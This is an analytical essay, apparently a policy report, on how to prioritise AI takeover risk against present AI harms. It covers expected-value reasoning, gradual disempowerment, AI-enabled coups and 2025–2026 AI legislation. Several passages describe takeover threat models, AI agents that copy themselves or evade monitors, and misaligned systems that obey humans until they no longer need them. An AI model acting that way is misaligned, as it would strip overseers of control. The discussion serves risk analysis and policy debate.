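Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, object that if a calculation includes an almost unlimited number of future people, even a 1% chance of affecting them outweighs everything in the present, including human rights. Far smaller chances can have the same effect. If a stranger promises to save 10^30 people in exchange for your wallet, a simple expected-value calculation could favor handing it over even though you think he is almost certainly lying.

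One reply is that ignoring tiny probabilities also has absurd results. It would mean ignoring a factory that exposes each of 300 million people to a one-in-two-million chance of death, even though we should expect 150 of them to die. The other reply is that the probabilities in the debate about AI are not tiny. Price makes this point about the claimed chances of disaster, but it only partly answers the objection, because the chance of a catastrophe could be 5% while the chance that a particular grant prevents it is one in ten million.

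A second objection is that we can't predict the long-run effects of what we do. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have spread Christianity by force, without realising how much good science could do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can include a category for possibilities we haven't thought of. But we still wouldn't know what probability or value to give that category, and those numbers could determine the result.

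They have a better reply for work with a specific purpose. Going shopping today may affect who is born in 500 years, but we have no reason to expect the effect to be good rather than bad. Research intended to make AI safer is presumably more likely to succeed than to backfire, though the 60% example shows that it may still not be the best choice.

A third objection is that the probabilities are only personal judgements, as Loi and colleagues also argue about forecasts of AGI. Price replies that important decisions often rely on such judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, though they had no large trials to prove it. NASA launched anyway, the seals failed, and seven people died. Price adds that refusing to estimate a risk doesn't avoid the decision, because doing nothing is also a choice.

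That is true, but the same case shows how unreliable such estimates can be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. Giving a range is more honest, but it may not settle the choice. If the second programme lowers the risk of extinction by somewhere between 0.1 and 10 in a million, it saves between 800 and 80,000 expected lives, which could be far fewer or far more than 10,000.

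The fourth objection is that some rights can't be outweighed. Loi and colleagues think expected-value calculations implicitly favour moral views that are easy to put into numbers. A calculation that can easily include a trillion future lives has no obvious place for a person's right not to be discriminated against.

Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid this problem by claiming only that we should choose the action with by far the best effects when it requires relatively little sacrifice from us and doesn't violate any serious moral constraint. A donor who chooses AI safety over bednets violates no such constraint.

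*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that moderate rights-based views allow people to override even the most serious constraints when enough is at stake. Most people probably agree, since they would break into a house to stop a bomb. But this reply also gives the critics a reason to worry, because if 10^24 lives always depend on what we do about AI, a government could use them to justify overriding almost any right.

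### How likely must a disaster be before we take it seriously?

Price summarises his argument as "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For example, emergency rooms check many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse than an unnecessary check.

Price concludes that dismissing the risk of takeover requires much stronger evidence than investigating it. As a very rough guide, he suggests that AI should be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about AI risk that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Their disagreement is a good reason not to dismiss the risk confidently, but also a reason not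 to be confident that disaster is coming.

An investigation can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to make a difference. A donor could save about 2,500 people by spending $10 million on bednets. If we count only people alive today, a $10 million investigation of takeover saves more lives in expectation when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 3 million.

Price's principle is a reason to assess the risk of takeover seriously, but it doesn't determine how much to spend afterwards or whether takeover should take priority over present harms. It also applies to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so we can't use it to decide how to divide money between them and AI.

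### Alternatives to a single calculation

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often compare problems by *importance* (how much good solving the problem would do), *tractability* (how much progress extra work would make) and *neglectedness* (how little others already spend on it). An extra $1 million increases funding by 10% in a $10 million field but by only 0.1% in a $1 billion field, so it may achieve more in the smaller field.

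Scoring problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness is a way to estimate the marginal expected value of working on them when nobody can estimate it directly. Takeover scores very highly on importance, while many present harms probably score better on tractability. Simply adding up rough scores can mislead, because a problem may be neglected for the good reason that nobody knows how to solve it.

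*Precaution* gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. Its strictest form, *maximin*, chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) explains the economist John Harsanyi's objection that someone who followed this rule might never cross a street. Maximin also gives little help in choosing whether a government should fund AI safety or court audits, because extinction is possible either way. A milder rule, such as requiring companies to test dangerous systems before releasing them, makes more sense, but anyone applying it still has to consider the costs.

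A third approach is to divide the money. The first grants in a field usually go to the best projects, so later grants tend to achieve less. The table shows an invented example with $40 million to spend.

| Each extra $10 million | Expected lives saved by work on present harms | Expected lives saved by work on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 160 |
| Second | 80 | 90 |
| Third | 60 | 50 |
| Fourth | 40 | 30 |

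Splitting the $40 million evenly between preventing takeover and reducing present harms saves the most expected lives, 430. Spending it all on takeover saves 330, and spending it all on present harms saves 280. But if the takeover estimates are ten times too high, all the money should go to present harms, and if they are ten times too low, it should all go to takeover. Diminishing returns therefore justify an even split only when the two kinds of work are about equally effective.

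Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that people who want to avoid risk, or who dislike relying on unclear probabilities, can also have good reason to give to several organisations instead of only the most promising one. A foundation whose trustees disagree about morality might divide its budget as a fair compromise, even if none of them thinks the division does the most good.

### How people divide money among existential risks

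Choosing among several existential risks requires a different calculation, because humanity has to survive all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, show that, surprisingly, a smaller reduction in one risk can be better than a larger reduction in another. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both would be 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

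The best way to divide a budget depends on the ratio between the chance of surviving each risk and how much that chance rises with each dollar. Elga and colleagues call this ratio *complacency*, and risks with a lower ratio should get more money. For example, suppose the chance of surviving risk A is 20%, the chance of surviving risk B is 30%, and every $10 million spent on either adds 2 percentage points. With $100 million to spend, the best plan is:

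| Plan | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million on each | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| $75 million on A, $25 million on B | 35% | 35% | 12.25% |
| $100 million on A | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Elga and colleagues gave 2,072 Americans similar problems, asking them to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the problem differently didn't help, even when the researchers showed participants, for each risk, how many times higher the chance of survival would be if the whole budget went to it. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its overall chance of survival.

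In a different experiment, reported in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which would cost them their whole bonus and stop them from earning more. They could pay to reduce the chance. Even if the chance were 2.5% in every round, someone who never paid would have only about an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds.

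The study by Elga and colleagues tested ordinary people, not officials, and assumed that each extra dollar was as effective as the last. Its multiplication rule matters much less when the risks are small. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving one danger and a 90% chance of surviving another, raising the 90% by half a percentage point is only about 10% more valuable than raising the 99% by the same amount. The rule strongly favours work on AI only for people who think AI is very likely to destroy humanity.

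It also doesn't apply in the same way to a choice between preventing takeover and fixing biased court software. Surviving one existential risk is of little use if another kills everyone, but correcting a defendant's score helps that person even if a takeover happens later.

### Disagreements about facts and values

People can disagree about priorities because they expect different things to happen or because they care about different things. More evidence can help with disagreements about what will happen, but not necessarily with those about values.

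| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| How likely is takeover, and when might it happen? | Facts |
| How much would another $10 million reduce the risk? | Facts |
| How many people would an audit of court software help? | Facts |
| How many people might live in the future? | Facts |
| Is it a loss if future people never exist? | Values |
| May a government violate rights to prevent a catastrophe? | Values |
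| How bad is a wrongful debt compared with a death? | Mostly values, though evidence can show what the debt does to people |
| Should we discount later harms? | Both: investment returns are facts, but caring less about later people is a value |
| Should a tiny chance of a huge benefit count in full? | Values, or a disagreement about what is rational |

Many of these factual questions are very hard to answer and may not be settled soon. People's priorities depend on what they believe about the facts as well as on their values. A longtermist who thinks nobody yet knows how to prevent takeover might pay for court audits this year. Someone who cares only about people alive today might pay for takeover research because she expects takeover to happen in her lifetime.

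## Could near-term political damage lead to a lasting loss of human control?

Some researchers think the present harms of AI and an AI takeover are stages of one process. In their view, damage to elections, jobs and public trust could leave people unable to control AI later, or could itself add up to a permanent loss of control. If these researchers are right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. This matters to a donor choosing between court audits and takeover research, who usually treats the two as separate problems.

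The claim has several versions with very different outcomes. Civilisation might collapse, it might prosper while ordinary people lose all influence over it, or a few people might use AI to rule everyone else. None of these outcomes requires AI systems to suddenly turn against their developers, and some wouldn't be machine takeover.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term *decisive* for the usual takeover story, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

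The same event can therefore be much worse for a weakened society. If hackers cut off a country's electricity for three days, people who trust their government will probably follow instructions to save water and fuel, while those who think it is lying may hoard both.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario for 2040 called "perfect storm MISTER", after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It goes roughly like this:

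1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Governments watch almost everyone, so people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
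5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot.
6. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail too.
7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The first four steps are more extreme versions of things that already happen, and blackouts and market crashes have happened separately. The last step has no precedent, and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. She also gives no probabilities. The scenario would be an existential catastrophe, but it isn't a machine takeover, because at the end neither people nor machines are in charge.

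### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the army, so they can't neglect people completely. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

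AI could end the dependence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so preventing misalignment would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues think even slow, steady improvements in AI could have this effect.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $60 billion from taxes on wages and $10 billion from AI companies. An insurance firm replaces its claims staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Other industries follow, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Eventually taxes on wages bring in $10 billion a year and AI companies $60 billion. A month-long general strike would then cost the government about $0.8 billion in taxes on wages, down from $5 billion.

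The change also affects culture. The former claims staff get much of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, and the owners of those systems would like the staff to oppose higher taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that harmful ideas have always been limited because they tended to disappear along with any community they destroyed. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to each other might not be limited in this way.

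A small example dates from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. It did little harm, but users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of instructions can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model, so AI systems have helped to preserve Sydney.

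The government then pays the unemployed a basic income. This keeps them out of poverty, but they now depend on a state that hardly needs them. If they protest, AI surveillance helps the police find the organisers early, and automated security forces don't refuse orders. The country still holds elections, but politicians rely on AI to write laws and explain them.

Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome *relative disempowerment* if people remain comfortable but have little say. They call it *absolute disempowerment* if people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the second outcome to a short flowchart, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford to survive. The flowchart leaves out what voters or governments might do between those two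 steps.

There is little evidence for this process so far. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century. Their best historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. These cases suggest that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. However, Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and police force, and no country has yet been able to run with almost no human workers.

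The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, nevertheless gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks this would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is one person's judgement and is far above the survey medians for an AI catastrophe.

### People who use AI to seize power

Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed many people's help. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers, officials and analysts.

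They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Near-term political damage would make each of these easier. Courts that have lost their independence can't stop a president from buying AI systems loyal to him personally, and voters who no longer believe any news may not believe a report of it. A group already in office could also entrench itself without a coup by using AI to monitor opponents and manage elections. Governments already buy tools that track people's phones, but no known coup has relied on AI instead of soldiers.

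Most of humanity would then lose control, possibly for good, because AI guards don't age and might never turn against the rulers they protect. This wouldn't be a machine takeover, since some people would still be in charge.

A human coup could also lead to a machine takeover, because the plotters would have to give AI systems weapons and authority while removing the people who might have kept those systems in check. A coup works only if the AI systems obey, so its success would be weak evidence that they are not misaligned. The evidence is weak because a misaligned system might obey the plotters until it no longer needed them.

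### Institutions too weak to respond

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that current and near-term AI could be an *existential risk factor*. This term, from the philosopher Toby Ord, means something that may not threaten humanity's survival directly but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use or develop nuclear or biological weapons.

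They argue that existing AI can be a risk factor too. Countries that fear losing an AI race may cooperate less and take fewer safety precautions. Technology companies have also become powerful enough to resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the dispute shows that companies can pressure a government but doesn't show that they can overrule one.

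Suppose a laboratory discovers that its AI agents have copied themselves to computers in several countries. Governments have a week to agree on which data centres to switch off. If half of one country's legislature thinks the report is fake, and that country's main rival suspects a trick, the governments may miss the deadline.

This version needs the fewest assumptions, since it doesn't require AI to replace workers or soldiers, or society to collapse. But weak institutions are a risk factor, so they can make a takeover more likely only if AI systems become capable of one.

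### How strong is each link?

| Link | What people have observed | What remains an inference | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small harms make society fragile | Deepfakes, biased decisions and a trade in location data | The harms reinforce each other faster than society repairs them | Courts, journalists and voters who keep correcting them |
| A crisis in a fragile society becomes permanent | Financial crises and pandemics spread across borders | Survivors could not rebuild | Regions that escape the worst of the crisis |
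| AI takes over most work, and people lose influence | AI does some tasks, but labour's share of American GDP has long been stable | AI will do nearly all work more cheaply than people | Work that still needs people, or institutions that protect their influence |
| States that need citizens less stop serving them | Some oil-rich states are less responsive | Established democracies would change in the same way | Elections and courts that keep real power |
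| A small group replaces its human helpers with AI | Coups have failed when soldiers refused orders | AI systems would be capable enough and would obey | Systems that refuse illegal orders, or rivals with equally good AI |
| Weak institutions fail to stop dangerous AI | States compete over AI, and companies resist regulation | The delay would decide whether a takeover succeeds | Agreements made before the emergency |

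### Do societies recover?

The most obvious objection is that societies have survived terrible damage. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic harm, which may affect a tenth of humanity or more but allows eventual recovery, from existential harm, which is permanent. It says that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation may be possible, but cites research that finds this extremely unlikely.

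Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That shows a crisis can spread quickly, but economies largely recovered from COVID-19, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be permanent.

The objection is less convincing against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even brutal regimes depended on people, and that this dependence gave people some influence and helped bring down systems that failed to meet basic needs. If AI ended that dependence, past recoveries would be much weaker evidence about the future.

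Critics can also object that these stories require many steps. If a story has six steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, its overall chance is about 1.6%. Kasirzadeh answers a related complaint, that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by saying that complexity makes her model more realistic and shows what to monitor. That is a good reason to study the interactions, but it doesn't make any particular story more likely. A better reply is that many stories lead to the same outcome. If there were ten independent stories with a 1.6% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 15%. However, these stories share many of their steps, so a single safeguard might prevent several of them.

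Almost any harm could count as existential by this reasoning. For example, a corrupt town council weakens trust, distrust weakens governments, and weak governments might fail to control AI. Anyone who calls a harm a risk factor should therefore say which ability it damages, by how much, and why the damage would last. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for instance, was a grave injustice, but Dutch institutions could still change course.

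Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out the public's response and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that job losses can also lead to strikes and new laws. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's social protections might soften the effects of unemployment, so disempowerment might not be global.

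His criticism is largely fair, though Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries. But it shows only that people would probably resist, not that they would succeed, just as the Luddites resisted the power loom without stopping it. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't, which would leave the most powerful economies in the countries where people have the least influence.

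Jedlička still sees a possible danger in conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has put out of work. The conflict could start before AI can do what either side expects, just as a bank run can ruin a sound bank. He calls such a rupture a *social singularity*.

### What this means for priorities

Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms compound as to how superintelligence might fail. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. But even if the two are equally plausible, they may not deserve equal effort.

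For work on institutions, the expected-value calculation has two parts:

Reduction in extinction risk = reduction in the chance of institutional failure × extra extinction risk that the failure would cause

Suppose a $10 million programme to protect elections lowers the chance of institutional failure by 1 in 10,000. If such a failure would add 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, the programme lowers that risk by 1 in a million. This saves 8,000 expected lives among people alive today, compared with about 2,500 if the money were spent on bednets. If the failure would add only 0.001 percentage points, the programme saves 8 expected lives, and its supporters have to justify it by its benefits to voters now.

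Nobody has measured either number, and they surely differ between projects. Correcting one court's software helps the defendants but probably does little to help a country respond to dangerous AI. Keeping the police and army answerable to independent courts could matter much more, because several routes to a permanent loss of control depend on security forces that answer to nobody else.

Some remedies for present harms could strengthen the links between near-term political damage and a lasting loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that protects its citizens from harmful AI content by deciding what they may see gains more power over how they understand the world. Controls meant to protect voters from deepfakes might later help a government stay in office against voters' wishes.

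## Which policies serve both concerns, and where do they compete?

A government can pass a law without first deciding how likely takeover is. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that people who disagree about near-term and long-term AI can still support the same policies. They call this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, a term from constitutional law, where judges often agree on a verdict but not on the principles that justify it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 came about similarly. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the preparatory discussions, reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

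Brauner and Chan make a case for auditing AI laboratories that appeals to people with either concern. Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military AI as possible areas of agreement, but they think the chance of a truce with the harshest critics of existential risk may be slim.

People who want to address both near-term effects and takeover can agree on a word such as "audit" or "incident" and still mean very different things by it. A law's definitions usually determine which concern it serves.

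### Four measures with something for both sides

Incident reporting rules require developers to tell a regulator about serious failures by a deadline. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, but not a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of black applicants. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so the same reporting system could cover both kinds of failure.

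Incident reports help guard against loss of control because they let a regulator spot patterns across companies. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. But companies can report only what they notice, and OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

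Independent audits let outsiders check a company's claims. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but these test for bias. A law that requires one kind of audit doesn't provide the other, because comparing how often a tool selects men and women doesn't show whether a monitor would catch an AI agent copying itself.

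Both kinds of audit can suffer from conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent such conflicts. Rules on auditors' independence may therefore be easier to agree on than rules on what auditors should measure.

Of the four measures, whistleblower protection probably serves both concerns most easily. The same law can protect an engineer who discovers that a credit model discriminates and one who discovers that an AI agent is evading its monitor. But legislators can write the law narrowly, as in California's SB 53, which gives its new protections mainly to employees who assess or manage the gravest risks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the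 EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has opened a channel for whistleblowers. All such schemes depend on people inside the company knowing what is going on, and fewer will know if AI systems take over more of the work.

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, which compensates victims and gives the developer a reason to be careful. It works best for harms the developer can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to remove the danger, although society would gain if it did. A takeover might also leave no court in which to sue the developer.

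Liability can still help against takeover by making smaller incidents expensive, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI may do. Whether it helps with near-term harms depends on what counts as damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone.

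### Open models and concentrated power

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it on their own computers and alter it. The developer can't monitor its users or withdraw it later. People who fear takeover worry that nobody can switch such a model off and that users can remove its safeguards, while people who fear concentrated power see it as the main alternative to letting a few companies decide what everyone's chatbot says.

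The conflict over open models also exists within each camp. Open models help people run influence operations and make sexual deepfakes, but restricting them would leave a few companies and governments with exclusive access to the best AI, which is one of the conditions that could make a coup easier. Misalignment researchers also need open models so they can study their internal workings.

The EU exempts open models from some of its paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". That kind of dividing line seems sensible. One more open model that can write propaganda changes little, but the first that could reliably break into company networks would change a lot. There is a case for delaying the release of models near the line, because a company can publish a model six months late but can't take it back once it's out.

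### Should computing power or use trigger the rules?

Some laws apply to a model based on the computing power used to train it. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Training at that threshold would take almost four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second.

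A threshold like this spares small companies and applies before anyone uses the model. The early timing matters for loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and had not been put to ordinary use. But the Dutch benefits algorithm and the American court software would have fallen far below the threshold. Thresholds also become outdated, because better training methods make smaller models more capable.

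Other laws depend on what people use a system for. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit, education, policing and the courts. These laws can cover a simple program that does serious harm, but they may miss a dangerous model that a company is still testing. Governments with enough time and staff can use both triggers, as the EU does.

### Europe's two timetables

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models address both concerns, since the code of practice that providers can sign to show compliance lists both loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its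 first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risks.

The EU had planned to start applying its rules on most high-risk uses on the same day. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Some systems may remain exempt for longer. If a company starts selling CV-screening software to private employers in 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after the 2027 date.

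The EU's powers over advanced models took effect on time, while protection for job applicants slipped by 16 months, which looks like what critics of takeover talk predicted. However, the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their enforcement authorities. Dropping the model rules would probably not have produced the missing standards, because national authorities will do much of the work on high-risk uses, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

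The EU has also introduced several near-term protections on time. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, manipulative techniques and, with some exceptions, software that infers workers' emotions. Since August 2026, people who publish deepfakes have had to disclose them. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

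The AI Office shares responsibility for enforcing that ban with national authorities, so the same office now has to handle both "nudification" apps and OpenAI's agents. Some of the expertise should carry over. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image generator can break the ban if it foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector who can tell whether a company's safeguards work will be useful for both problems, but the two will compete for that inspector's time.

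Checking companies' claims about their most powerful models takes even more specialised staff. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups and several allies, including Stuart Russell, complain that the strictest duties still rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, including those about computing power and test results.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

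American states have mostly written separate laws for the two concerns. About 30 have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, which would do nothing about an escaped AI agent. Not all of these laws require disclaimers, according to KPBS. Free-speech law also limits these laws, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's.

California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model evades its developer's control. It would probably not cover a deepfake that misled voters. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers, but another Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that discriminates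 against workers or applicants.

Utah came closest to deliberately combining the two concerns. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and a child-protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. It would also have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. The kind of coalition Stix and Maas hoped for formed in a House committee, which approved the bill without dissent, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed".

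| Law or bill | What triggers it | Near-term harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Type of model, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Yes, including manipulation | Yes |
| EU high-risk duties, from 2027 and 2028 | Use | Yes | Only indirectly, for example in power grids |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Use and missing safeguards | Yes | No |
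| State laws on campaign deepfakes | Use | Yes | No |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Use | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Mainly computing power and company size | Little | Yes |
| Utah's HB 286 (failed) | Computing power, revenue and use by minors | Yes, for children | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Computing power, revenue and spending | Little | Yes |

Congress could override many of these state laws (*preemption*), but it had not done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none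 of the administration's actions is a statute.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices. The lawsuits may have contributed to that change.

The administration therefore put pressure on a Colorado law about near-term harms and a Utah one that was partly about catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of California's and New York's laws. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, so that the federal law would set only a minimum. Obernolte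 has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Companies reasonably complain that state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can collect to do so. His group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing, because it rests on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Fiefia replies that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is a strong argument against freezing state laws before a federal law has been shown to work.

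### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on this dispute. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

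| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They don't show that Leading the Future was more effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

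The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the result is poor evidence that money decides such races. The attack may have backfired, since Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's employees.

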